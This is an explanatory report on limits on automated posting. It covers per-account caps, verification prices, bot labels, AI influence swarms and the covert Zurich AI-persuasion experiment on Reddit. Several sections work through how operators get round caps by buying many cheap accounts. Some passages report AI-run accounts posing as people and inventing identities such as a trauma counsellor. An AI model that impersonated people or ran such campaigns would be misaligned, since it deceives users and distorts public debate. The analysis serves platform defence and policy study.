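# Limits on Automated Posting: Caps, Human Verification and Bot Labels on Online Platforms

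## What problem are posting limits meant to solve?

Posting limits restrict how much an account on an online platform may publish. Platforms use them mainly against automated accounts. They often also set higher limits for people who have passed a verification check or who pay, and require automated accounts to identify themselves, as California law does in some cases. X, formerly Twitter, applied posting limits in 2026. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make all of these measures harder to enforce, because a program can now write posts that pass for a person's at almost no cost.

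An automated account, or bot, is one whose posts come wholly or mostly from software. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it, and may run one bot or thousands. A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model to read what others write, decide how to respond and post the result, with little or no human direction.

### Useful bots and harmful ones

Many bots are useful. X's *About automated account labels* gives the examples of accounts that warn of disasters or help people find vaccine appointments. X's *Automation rules*, last updated in April 2026, also let developers post weather data and news feeds automatically, and let one developer run several accounts that announce when the Hubble Space Telescope passes over different cities. Other useful bots reply to posts with translations.

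On Reddit, a site of thousands of topical forums called subreddits, bots do much of the routine upkeep. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) collected the posting histories of 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots. They sorted the accounts by behaviour into 18 types, four of which handle moderation, governance or utility jobs. The busiest bot by far is AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation tool, which has posted more than 600 million comments since July 2015. A cap based on volume alone would restrict AutoModerator before any spammer. The sample leans towards benign bots, because Sun and colleagues kept only accounts with at least ten "good bot" or "bad bot" votes from users, and a covert bot may well disappear before it collects ten. The study therefore shows that useful bots are numerous and varied, but not what share of all bots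 they make up.

Harmful bots include spammers, which push products or links at as many people as possible, and scam accounts, which lead people to fraudulent pages or talk them out of money. Others fake grassroots opinion, which researchers call astroturfing. In a recent case that combined spam and astroturfing, marketing firms used AI agents to flood Reddit, particularly the subreddit r/biohackers, with promotional and fake posts, according to *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents. The firms also wanted to reach people outside the forum. ChatGPT and Google's AI search draw on Reddit, so a recommendation planted there can appear in a chatbot's answer to a health question.

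Useful and harmful accounts can both be automated, and X restricts particular uses of automation rather than automation itself. It bars operators from publishing substantially similar posts across several accounts, running several accounts for the same purpose, or sending automatic replies to strangers found by keyword. Operators need X's written approval in advance to run a bot that writes its replies with AI.

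### What language models changed

Rules against duplication are suited to catching an older kind of bot. Earlier influence campaigns needed large teams, hand-written scripts and fixed messages, and their accounts tended to resemble one another. Detection systems therefore looked for groups of accounts whose activity was too similar to be independent. This worked well against what *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls "copy-paste" bots.

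*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes fox8, a network of Twitter bots whose operator apparently used ChatGPT to write replies. The bots sometimes chatted with each other. The researchers found 1,205 tweets that revealed the use of a language model, typically because they contained a refusal that began with a phrase such as "as an AI language model". About 81% of these came from instructions to write material that OpenAI's guidelines forbid. The operator could have removed the most obvious trace with a simple filter for such phrases, so fox8 is weak evidence of how easy it would be to catch a more careful operator.

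Since then the refusals have become avoidable too, because an operator can run a model on a private machine where no provider monitors its use. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) gave four small models eight political personas, each with an ideology, a tone and a style of argument, and had them respond to 180 threads from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue with them. The models wrote 11,520 replies on ordinary hardware, and one of the four, also running locally, graded every reply, including its own. The persona affected the output more than the choice of model did, and replies written to counter somebody's argument were more extreme. Olejnik posted none of the replies online and did not measure their effect on readers. But he showed that one person can produce and check political replies in bulk, each fitted to its thread, without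 staff or a company's permission.

Operators who don't mind using a company's model pay very little. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list from autumn 2026, puts the cheapest GPT-6 model, Luna, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million tokens written (a token is a word or a piece of one). A bot that reads 1,000 tokens of conversation and writes an 80-token reply costs its operator

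1,000 × $0.10/1,000,000 + 80 × $0.50/1,000,000 = $0.00014,

or $140 for a million replies. The sum leaves out the accounts, which cost extra and which matter a good deal later on. But text has stopped being the expensive part.

As a result, the wording of posts is becoming less useful for detecting bots. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) says that systems relying on post content face "gradual erosion" as bots driven by language models spread, and recommends ensuring that the evidence from an account's behaviour is strong enough to stand alone. Behaviour may not be entirely reliable either, since Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to vary their posting rhythms as well. Olejnik is a little more hopeful, because his personas stayed so consistent across threads that the consistency itself might help identify them.

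### Three harms that need different remedies

The term "the bot problem" covers at least three problems, and a measure that works on one may do nothing for another.

Crowding out is the harm that comes from the volume of automated posts. A feed has limited room and a reader has limited time, so each automated post displaces something else, even if it is accurate. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) simulated this in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*. Every account in the simulation has a feed of fixed length. At each step, an account either posts something new or reshares an item from its feed, choosing the more appealing items more often. When no human follows any bot, the bots are harmless. Once humans follow about 1% of the bots, the average quality of what circulates drops abruptly, and beyond that point it hardly matters how appealing the bots' messages are. The drop is partly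 due to the assumption that every bot message has zero quality, which isn't true of useful automated posts such as flood warnings. But crowding out can happen without that assumption, as long as feeds are short and posts are numerous. In *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, the trade reporter Hutchinson (2026) writes that AI-generated content is "steadily overwhelming human-created posts" on real platforms, though this is an assessment, not a measurement.

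Bots can also give a false impression of how many people hold a view, and this takes far fewer posts. Twenty accounts that praise a supplement look like twenty satisfied customers. If one agency runs them all, a reader will overcount the supplement's supporters, however carefully they read each post. Schroeder and colleagues connect this to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that many people's pooled judgements can beat an expert's. Pooling works only if the judgements are independent, and those from accounts under one operator are not. On some platforms, fake votes are more common than spam posts, and a limit on posting does not restrict them. According to Reddit's figures for early 2026, reported in Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, the platform each day revoked close to two million fake votes and caught roughly 25,000 spam posts and comments.

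A bot can deceive someone about who is speaking in a single conversation. Someone who argues politics with a stranger for an hour, or confides in one, may want to know that the stranger is a program, even if it runs only one account and posts ten times a day. When Reddit began to tag permitted bots "[App]" in 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave as the reason that users should know "when you're talking to a person and when you're not", according to Social Media Today. X asks operators to label their bots and link each one to a human-run account.

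Automated posting can flood a feed or mislead its readers, and either harm can easily occur without the other. A clearly labelled bot that reports every minor earthquake on Earth can fill a feed without misleading anybody, and the label does not reduce the number of posts. A daily cap would not stop five hundred unlabelled accounts from each posting once in support of the same petition, which takes up almost no space but badly distorts the apparent level of support.

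### Total exposure

A simple identity helps to keep track of what each measure can do:

**total exposure = number of accounts × posts per account × views per post**

Total exposure is the number of times people see an operator's posts in a given period. It equals the number of accounts multiplied by the average number of posts per account and the average number of views per post. For example, an operator with 1,000 accounts that each post 20 times a day, at 50 views per post, gets a million views a day. If the platform caps every account at 5 posts a day, exposure falls to 250,000. If the operator then opens another 3,000 accounts and they do as well as the first thousand, exposure returns to a million. The effect of a cap therefore depends on how hard it is to get more accounts, which the cap doesn't change.

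| Measure | What it means | Factor it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Per-account cap | A limit on how many posts, replies or messages one account may send in a set time | Posts per account |
| Proof of personhood | Evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other such account | Number of accounts |
| Verified-human tier | Higher limits or more visibility for accounts that pass a check or pay | Number of accounts that enjoy full posting and full views |
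| Reach limit | The post stays online, but the platform shows it to fewer people | Views per post |
| Platform-wide cap | A limit on all the automated content a platform accepts or shows | The combined total for all operators |
| Bot label | A visible notice that an account is automated | None directly; it acts on how readers take what they see |

Hutchinson lists Snapchat's decision to stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed. This works like a reach limit because the videos can stay up, but fewer people come across them.

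Published figures usually cover only part of the identity. *AI-driven disinformation*, a policy article, repeats an often-quoted estimate that bots wrote about 19% of tweets on the 2016 US presidential election. That is a share of posts, the product of the first two factors, and doesn't show whether anyone saw them. Reddit's 2026 figures cover more of the identity. The company said it blocked 23 million spam views a day, or about 920 for each of the 25,000 items it caught. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two counts may not refer to the same items, but it suggests why a platform might prefer to act on views. An item that gets past the cap does very little harm if nobody sees it.

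The identity fits crowding out best. It is a poorer guide to false impressions of support, because 500 accounts with one post each can mislead readers far more than one account with 500 posts, even at equal exposure. Exposure is also not the same as influence. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation, ran a large campaign on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues note in their review of the case that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and that researchers could not detect any effect on opinions or turnout.

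### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder and 21 colleagues, including the computer scientist Dawn Song and the Nobel laureate journalist Maria Ressa, use the Russian campaign as their example of a campaign before AI. It relied on people, who are expensive, change course slowly and need sleep. They warn that AI removes those limits. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt as people respond, need minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms. In terms of the identity, a swarm can cheaply raise the first two factors together and learn which posts raise the third.

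The documented evidence in the paper includes deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, laboratory studies in which language models shifted firmly held beliefs, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network. That network duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains with few human visitors, apparently so that AI companies will gather the text as training data. The swarm itself is a projection in which a single adversary could run thousands of personas, and the agents may test millions of small variations on their messages. The paper presents the resulting harms to democracy as "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money.

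A year or so later the documented side had not caught up. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They set out a ladder with four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct a set of synthetic personas with distinct identities.
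3. Agents adjust their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals for themselves, a level the authors regard as speculative.

One state-backed campaign matches the lowest level of the ladder. Its operators published more articles after they started using AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The lack of evidence for the higher levels is less reassuring than it might seem, because a swarm that worked as described would be hard to distinguish from a crowd of real people. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that swarms are already operating, and the paper does not make that claim.

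They first expect a hybrid, in which AI supplies volume, translation and variations while people supply judgement, local knowledge and accounts. Influencers, activists or apparently ordinary citizens, some of them verified, may choose AI-written messages, edit them and post them under their own names. This would be a problem for posting limits, because every account in such a campaign could belong to a different real person, pass any human verification check and stay well under the cap.

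## How does a per-account cap work, and what does it cost an operator with many accounts?

Under a per-account cap, the platform counts each account's posts and refuses any above the limit. An operator can still post more by adding accounts, so the cap mainly raises the operator's costs. The increase depends mostly on the price of another account and slightly on how the platform counts posts.

### Three ways of counting

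Engineers designed the usual counting methods to keep servers running. Stripe, a payments company, uses them to reject millions of requests a month. Tarjan's *Scaling your API with rate limiters* explains that many of those requests come from customers' runaway test scripts. X also gives reliability as the reason for its limits. The methods work well against runaway scripts because the people running them have no motive to open a second account, whereas a spammer does.

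The simplest method is the fixed window. The platform counts an account's posts and resets the count to zero at a regular time, such as midnight. Its weakness is that an account can post up to the limit on each side of the reset. Under a cap of 50 posts a day, an account can post 50 times just before midnight and 50 times just after, which makes 100 posts in a few minutes. *Rate-limiting algorithms compared*, a guide from the security vendor Arcjet, also gives twice the limit as the worst case at a boundary.

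A platform could instead store the time of every post and count those from the past 24 hours. That is exact, but it takes a lot of memory and processing at scale. The sliding window gets close to the same answer with two numbers per account. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes the version used at Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from hostile traffic. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute. A visitor made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. A window that covers the last 60 seconds still includes 45 seconds of the previous minute, or three quarters of it, so the estimate is

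42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5 requests.

One more request takes the visitor over the limit. The method assumes that the 42 requests were evenly spaced, which may be false, but the error is small. Cloudflare checked 400 million requests from 270,000 sources and found that it had wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of the requests.

The token bucket, which Stripe uses, allows short bursts on purpose. Each account has an imaginary bucket that gains tokens at a steady rate up to a maximum. A post uses up one token, and the platform refuses a post if the bucket is empty. Take a bucket that holds 10 tokens and gains one every half hour:

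- At 9:00 the bucket is full. Someone watching a televised debate posts ten comments in 20 minutes and empties it.
- The platform refuses an eleventh comment at 9:21. At 9:30 a token arrives, and one more post can go through.
- If the person posts nothing more, the bucket is full again at 14:00.

In any period, the maximum number of posts the account can make is the bucket's capacity plus the number of tokens that arrive. Over 24 hours that is 10 + 48 = 58 posts, and the long-run maximum averages 48 a day. A program that posts exactly once every half hour reaches that average and is never refused.

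The choice between these methods matters much more to people, who tend to post in bursts, than to an operator, whose software can delay posts until the cap allows them. The operator's costs depend on how many posts the cap allows per day in the long run.

### What the platform counts, and against whom

Platforms differ in what they count as a post, and X counts replies separately. An unverified account on X may publish 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, down from 2,400 updates. Because the reply limit is four times as high, the cap restricts an operator less if its bots mostly reply. X also limits accounts to 500 direct messages and 400 new follows a day.

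Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, uses a single points budget instead. According to Bluesky's *Rate Limits*, an account has 5,000 points an hour and 35,000 a day. Creating a record uses three points, changing one uses two, and deleting one uses one. Posts and likes are both records, and an account can create up to 11,666 records a day in any mixture. Bluesky took its most active human users into account when it set the budget, because it wanted to constrain spammy bots, such as those that follow everyone on the network, without affecting any human users. An operator could still publish 10,000 posts a day from one account without exceeding the budget, though Bluesky's moderators might well remove the account for other reasons.

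The period a cap covers also matters, because a daily limit alone would let an account publish its whole allowance at once. X therefore divides its daily limit into smaller ones for each half hour, and Bluesky has an hourly limit as well as a daily one. Shorter periods spread an operator's posts over the day without reducing the total.

The platform also has to decide whose posts to add together. There are several candidates:

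| Counted against | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account | X adds up an account's actions on the web, on phones and through its API, the interface that programs use | An operator can hold many accounts |
| Network address | Bluesky allows 3,000 requests per address every five minutes | Many people may share one address |
| Device or browser | Cloudflare can group requests by cookie or other characteristics | The platform relies on information that the visitor's software sends |
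| API client or key | Blue, a small software product, limits each key | One user can hold several keys |
| Server | Bluesky limits new servers that join its network to 10,000 events a day | One busy server may host many legitimate users |

WarmHub's *Rate Limiting*, the documentation of another small product, warns that when requests are counted by network address, people behind one corporate network or VPN share a single allowance. An address limit strict enough to stop a bot network could therefore stop everyone in an office or university from posting. Cloudflare originally counted by address, and Cloudflare's *Introducing Advanced Rate Limiting* presents the wider choice of characteristics to count by as a defence against bots that spread requests over many addresses.

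Blue's *Rate Limits* describes a limit on each user on top of the limit on each key, so developers gain nothing by spreading requests over several keys. Blue can enforce this because it knows which keys belong to which user. A social platform would similarly like to apply a single limit to all of an operator's accounts, but it would have to know which accounts share an operator, and operators have good reason to hide that.

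### The Sybil result

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when someone defeats a per-account rule by controlling many accounts that appear independent. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is the standard treatment of the problem. It covers peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that belong to strangers store files or do work for one another. Such a network might keep copies of a file on five machines so that one bad machine does no harm. This precaution fails if the five machines are really one machine using five names.

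In Douceur's model, a computer's only information about the others comes from the messages they send. To determine whether two names belong to different machines, it can use a trusted authority, its own tests, or endorsements from other machines. Douceur proved that tests and endorsements can establish little without the authority.

The computer could run its own test by asking each newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing time. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest machine can pass as 50 machines. Even that limit holds only if everybody takes the test at the same time. If newcomers arrive one after another, the attacker can use the same hardware to pass the test under any number of names, one at a time.

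Vouching does no better, because if the network admits anyone whom *q* existing members vouch for, *q* false members can admit an unlimited number of others. If members test newcomers at different times, one weak machine can also present a different name to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, that machine can obtain 100 identities without help from any false members.

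Douceur concluded that a large network without a central authority can rule out Sybil attacks only if all participants have nearly equal resources and all tests happen at once, conditions that no real system meets.

Unlike a peer-to-peer network, a social platform has a central authority, the company that runs it, so the result doesn't make a cap unenforceable. The company could in principle require proof of personhood. But if it accepts anyone who can receive a code by text message, it gives up most of its advantage, because it tests each newcomer separately and each test costs an operator about the same as anybody else. Someone who wants one account can use a phone they already own, and an operator can get 200 accounts by paying for each verification.

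Verification by text message also relies on mobile carriers, which issue numbers to paying customers and have no general duty to limit each person to one. Douceur described a similar dependence in systems that identify machines by network address. These systems rely, perhaps without their designers noticing, on the body that allocates addresses, and he warned that an unrelated change in the allocation could break their security.

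### The operator's daily cost

Since the operator can buy more accounts, the effect of a cap is a matter of arithmetic:

**daily cost = (V/r) × (a/L) + V × g**

Here V is the number of posts the operator wants per day and r is the cap, so the operator needs V/r accounts. Each account costs a and lasts L days before the platform removes it, so it costs a/L per day. The last term is the cost of generating the text, where g is the price per post.

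Suppose an operator wants to make 10,000 posts a day, pays $0.10 per account and keeps each account for 10 days. Each account then costs one cent a day. Under a cap of 2,400 posts per account per day, the operator needs 5 accounts (4.17, rounded up) and pays $0.05 a day. Under a cap of 50, the operator needs 200 accounts and pays $2 a day.

The text of 10,000 replies costs $1.40, at the $0.00014 a reply worked out earlier from OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Luna. When the platform cuts its cap from 2,400 to 50, the operator needs 40 times as many accounts, but the total cost rises only from $1.45 to $3.40 a day. Few operators would give up a campaign because of the extra $1.95.

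Now let the accounts cost $5 and last one day. The same 200 accounts cost $1,000 a day. The cases between show how price and lifetime combine:

| Price and life of an account | Cap of 2,400 (5 accounts) | Cap of 50 (200 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10, 10 days | $0.05 a day | $2 a day |
| $0.10, 1 day | $0.50 a day | $20 a day |
| $5, 10 days | $2.50 a day | $100 a day |
| $5, 1 day | $25 a day | $1,000 a day |

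These figures exclude the $1.40 for text, which is the same in every case. The tighter cap always multiplies the cost of accounts by 40, but the result is still small if that cost was close to zero. A cap raises an operator's costs much only when accounts are expensive and short-lived.

Dividing the formula by V gives the cost of one post, which makes the reason easier to see:

**cost per post = a/(r × L) + g**

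An account that posts r times a day for L days publishes r × L posts. Halving the cap therefore has the same effect on costs as halving the account's life or doubling its price. With ten-cent accounts that last ten days, the operator spends more on text than on accounts at any cap above about 71 posts a day. Text would still be the larger expense if a platform lowered its cap from 2,400 posts a day to 100.

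A tighter cap may raise the cost per post less than expected, because it may also make accounts last longer. Suppose a platform detects bots by what they publish, and on average removes an account after 500 posts. Under a cap of 50 posts per day, an account lasts ten days. Under a cap of 25, it lasts 20 days, and the operator still gets 500 posts for ten cents. The cost per post stays the same, though the operator has to run twice as many accounts at once to publish as much per day. Under the formula, halving the cap doubles the cost per post only if accounts last equally long whether they post a lot or a little.

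Whether $1,000 a day, or 10 cents a post, deters an operator depends on what the posts are worth to them. In 2022, about €10 bought 200 fake comments, or roughly 5 cents each, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). A seller charging that price would take in around $500 for 10,000 comments and lose money if the accounts alone cost $1,000. A government trying to influence an election doesn't need to make a profit and may pay anyway.

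### What an account costs

The ten-cent price comes from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers built to track the market for fake accounts. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone. Vendors with racks of SIM cards, known as SIM farms, receive the code for a fee, and the index records what they charge for more than 500 platforms in nearly every country.

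The researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. They calculated prices from four vendors at a time (the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* gives five) and kept others in reserve. They wanted vendors that published both price and stock, and they gave offers with more stock greater weight in the average price. The analysis, published in *Science*, covers 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025.

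The table gives average prices from that year and what they imply for an operator who keeps 200 accounts, each lasting 10 days.

| Country or platform | Average price of one verification | 200 accounts, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $98.60 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $64.80 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5.20 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1.60 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $20.40 |
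| Telegram | $0.89 | $17.80 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | $2.20 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | $2.00 |

Each country's price is an average across platforms, and each platform's price is an average across countries. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID to buy one. Governments and phone companies set those rules, so a platform's protection against fake accounts depends partly on decisions it doesn't control.

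Japan's prices may not protect Japanese users of X much, however, because an operator can register accounts wherever numbers are cheap and then post about any country. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections and most users will never know. The price that matters on such platforms is therefore the lowest one available, and the $5 in the worked example is far more than an operator on X has to pay. WhatsApp and Telegram are different because they tie each account to a visible phone number, and a foreign number looks suspicious.

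The researchers found some support for this explanation in prices before elections. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price of an account rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an operator has less need for a local number. They suspect that influence operations drive the increase, which is plausible, but the price data don't show who bought the accounts.

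A platform's own checks can also raise the price. The Jerusalem Post reported that in late 2025 a US phone number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. The difference may reflect stricter vetting at WhatsApp, which also screens users by technical and behavioural signals. Roozenbeek describes X as "quite lax compared to others" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). At $3, the operator with 200 accounts that last ten days would pay $60 a day, 30 times as much as at ten cents, under the same cap.

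List prices somewhat understate the cost because some verifications fail. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the gap came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but platforms can often recognise and block them, while a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If a vendor charges for failures, a ten-cent verification that works 21% of the time costs 48 cents per success, and the operator's 200 accounts cost about $9.50 a day instead of $2.

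Governments have begun to restrict the supply of phone numbers used to register accounts. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned registration by third parties, and vendors stopped offering Russian numbers as of September 2025, but vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. A ban in one country removes one source of cheap accounts, and the average price on X will rise much only if the remaining sources are more expensive.

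### How long an account lasts

An account's lifetime matters as much as its price, but there is less evidence about it. The best recent test is in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), for which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, bought fake engagement on seven platforms. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports the results. Between September and November 2025, the centre spent about €252 on more than 100,000 units of fake engagement from over 30,000 accounts. Four weeks later, X had removed 82% of the fake accounts, Bluesky 55%, Facebook 39% and Instagram 22%.

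A rough conversion turns these shares into lifetimes. If a platform removes accounts at a constant rate, the share that survives 28 days is e^(−28/L). On X 18% survived, so

L = 28 / −ln(0.18) ≈ 16 days.

The same calculation gives lifetimes of about 35 days for Bluesky, 57 for Facebook and 113 for Instagram. The ten-day lifetime in the worked example therefore slightly overstates the operator's costs. With 16 days, the 200 accounts on X cost about $1.25 a day. These lifetimes are approximate, and probably too short, because the accounts had existed for an unknown time before the test. The accounts also belonged to sellers of fake engagement, and accounts that post all day may attract attention sooner.

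Accounts can have much shorter lives. *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (2011), a study of more than a million accounts that Twitter had suspended, found that 77% of the spam accounts Twitter identified were gone within a day of their first tweet. The figure overstates Twitter's success because it leaves out spam accounts the company never noticed, and those spammers did not have language models. Still, it suggests that a one-day life is plausible for crude spam. But at ten cents an account, the operator would pay only $20 even if accounts lasted one day, so fast removal needs to be combined with a higher account price.

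### The price of text

The cost of text is the most certain number in the formula and the one platforms can least affect, and it is falling. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* set the price of the previous Luna model, from 30 July 2026, at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. At those rates 10,000 replies cost $2.96, more than twice what they cost with GPT-6 Luna a few months later. An operator who used GPT-6 Astra, whose rates are a hundred times GPT-6 Luna's, would pay $140 a day for text, far more than the $2 for accounts, but short replies hardly need such a model.

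*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) estimated that a fully automated operation would always have lower marginal costs than a manual one. It also noted that comparing cost per post probably understates the operator's gain, because a language model is less prone to the copying that exposes human propagandists. In the formula, a language model may therefore both reduce g and lengthen L.

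### Costs outside the formula

The formula treats a verified phone number as a complete account. In practice, an operator also needs devices, or software that imitates them, and network addresses that can't all be traced to one place, because platforms look for accounts that share these traits. Anton Dek, the study's other co-lead, told the University of Cambridge that some platforms ban a network address after a failed registration. SIM farms sell disguised connections for the same reason.

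These costs recur for as long as an account is in use. If d is the daily upkeep of one account, the formula becomes

**daily cost = (V/r) × (a/L + d) + V × g**

Suppose upkeep is five cents per account per day. The 5 accounts under the looser cap would cost $0.30 a day, and the 200 under the tighter cap would cost $12. The simple formula may therefore understate a cap's effect, especially when accounts are cheap to buy but expensive to run. Upkeep might explain part of the gap between the market price of a fake comment, 5 cents in 2022, and the cost in the worked example, about a thirtieth of a cent. The seller's labour and profit, and the higher price of text at the time, would explain some of the rest.

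An operator with many accounts also risks losing them all at once, which an average account lifetime doesn't show. If a platform finds a trait that all 200 accounts share, it can remove them in one afternoon, and the operator can't post until new accounts are ready. A tighter cap helps the platform because the operator needs more accounts to post the same amount, and 200 accounts leave more evidence of a common owner than 5 do.

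The biggest omission is the audience, since a new account has no followers and few people may see what it posts. Operators can buy accounts that already have followers, but these are sold in a different market. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined accounts for sale on five platforms and found a median of more than 7,000 followers. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 accounts on Fameswap, a marketplace for such accounts, with asking prices totaling $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. Asking prices can be unrealistic, and 16 listings exceeded $1 million. In the 1,590 sales that disclosed an amount, buyers paid about $730 on average.

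At $730 an account, 200 accounts that each last ten days would cost $14,600 a day. An operator with a real audience would need far fewer accounts, since each post would reach more people. Replies depend less on followers, because they appear beneath a post that already has readers. The ten-cent price is therefore a fair guide for operators who flood replies or want to look like a crowd, but not for those who want a following of their own.

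## Do AI-run accounts post enough to hit a cap?

A cap affects an account only if it would otherwise post more than the cap allows. The cost formula in the previous section assumed that every account posts up to the limit, but many operators don't want to post that much. In the operations researchers have measured, posting rates range from about one to perhaps several hundred posts per account per day.

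X's limits are useful for comparison because X has used both a loose one (2,400 posts a day) and a tight one (50 original posts and 200 replies a day). According to Roboin Blog (2026), before the change in May 2026 an account could post 50 times per half hour, and reposts counted towards the total. An unverified account can now make only 50 original posts a day. The current wording of the limit does not mention reposts.

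### The Zurich experiment

Olejnik's AI personas, described earlier, answered threads from r/ChangeMyView, but their replies were never posted. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on the subreddit, which has almost four million users, without telling anyone. Users there award a "delta" to replies they find convincing, so deltas can serve as a measure of persuasion.

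The researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, describe their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*. Their software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned each of the others at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the language model saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalization:** the model also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
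- **Community Aligned:** the reply came from a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and another model chose the winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher read the winning reply to check that it was harmless. One of the accounts posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
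|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community Aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

All three conditions beat the human baseline clearly. Personal information made little difference, and imitating the community's style seems to have hurt.

These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on, because the researchers dropped posts that users or moderators later deleted. The rates could be off if the deletions were related to how the conversations went. But even if none of the dropped posts would have produced a delta, the rates would probably still be above the human figure of 2.7%. They would be about 8%, 8% and 4% if the dropped posts were spread evenly across the conditions.

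Other doubts are harder to quantify. Alpert and Adams (2025) object in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the researchers did not control for bots or trolls, so some of the "people" who changed their minds may also have been language models. The AI accounts could also invent life stories to suit their arguments, and some of their advantage may have come from that rather than from better reasoning. A delta also doesn't show whether the change of mind lasted.

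For posting limits, the most important result is how little the accounts had to post. They published 1,783 comments in roughly four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is

1,783 / 120 days ≈ 15 comments a day

across all the accounts together. One free X account could post that many under today's limits. If it used its full allowance of 200 replies a day, it could get through the whole experiment in nine days.

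*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that, according to the researchers, 13 AI-run accounts on r/ChangeMyView averaged about 10 to 15 posts a day. This must be the combined total, because ten posts a day from each account would have produced more than 15,000 comments over the experiment. Each account therefore commented about once a day, and together they contributed roughly 0.2% of the subreddit's approximately 7,000 daily posts. A per-account cap could have slowed them only if it allowed one comment a day, which would also have prevented people from holding a conversation there.

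### How many of the accounts did Reddit catch?

The researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit's filters had shadow-banned 21 of them (62%), so those accounts could still see the subreddit but nobody else could see their posts. Posting volume probably did not trigger the bans. According to the researchers, nobody on r/ChangeMyView suggested during the experiment that AI had written the comments.

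The other 13 accounts were still active when the moderators published their names in April 2025. If Reddit had kept removing accounts at the rate of the first two weeks, almost none of the 34 would have lasted four months. The previous section's estimates of account lifetimes assumed a constant rate of removal, which was badly wrong on Reddit. Most of the risk came in the first two weeks, and an account that survived them had a good chance of staying as long as its operator wanted. This is only one group of 34 accounts, but it suggests that an average lifetime can hide a minority that last far longer than the rest.

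### Objections to the experiment

r/ChangeMyView forbids undisclosed AI-generated comments, and its moderators say they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team list some of the identities that the accounts assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also object that the researchers compiled personal profiles of users, and that they switched from the "values based arguments" that the university's ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without going back to it. Alpert and Adams add that the prompts falsely told the models that the participants had given informed consent.

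The researchers replied that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that malicious operators would not ask for consent either. The last point is true, but it doesn't explain why a university needed to experiment without consent on people who had come to discuss their opinions in good faith. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions. However, that kind of study can't show how users respond to a bot they think is a person.

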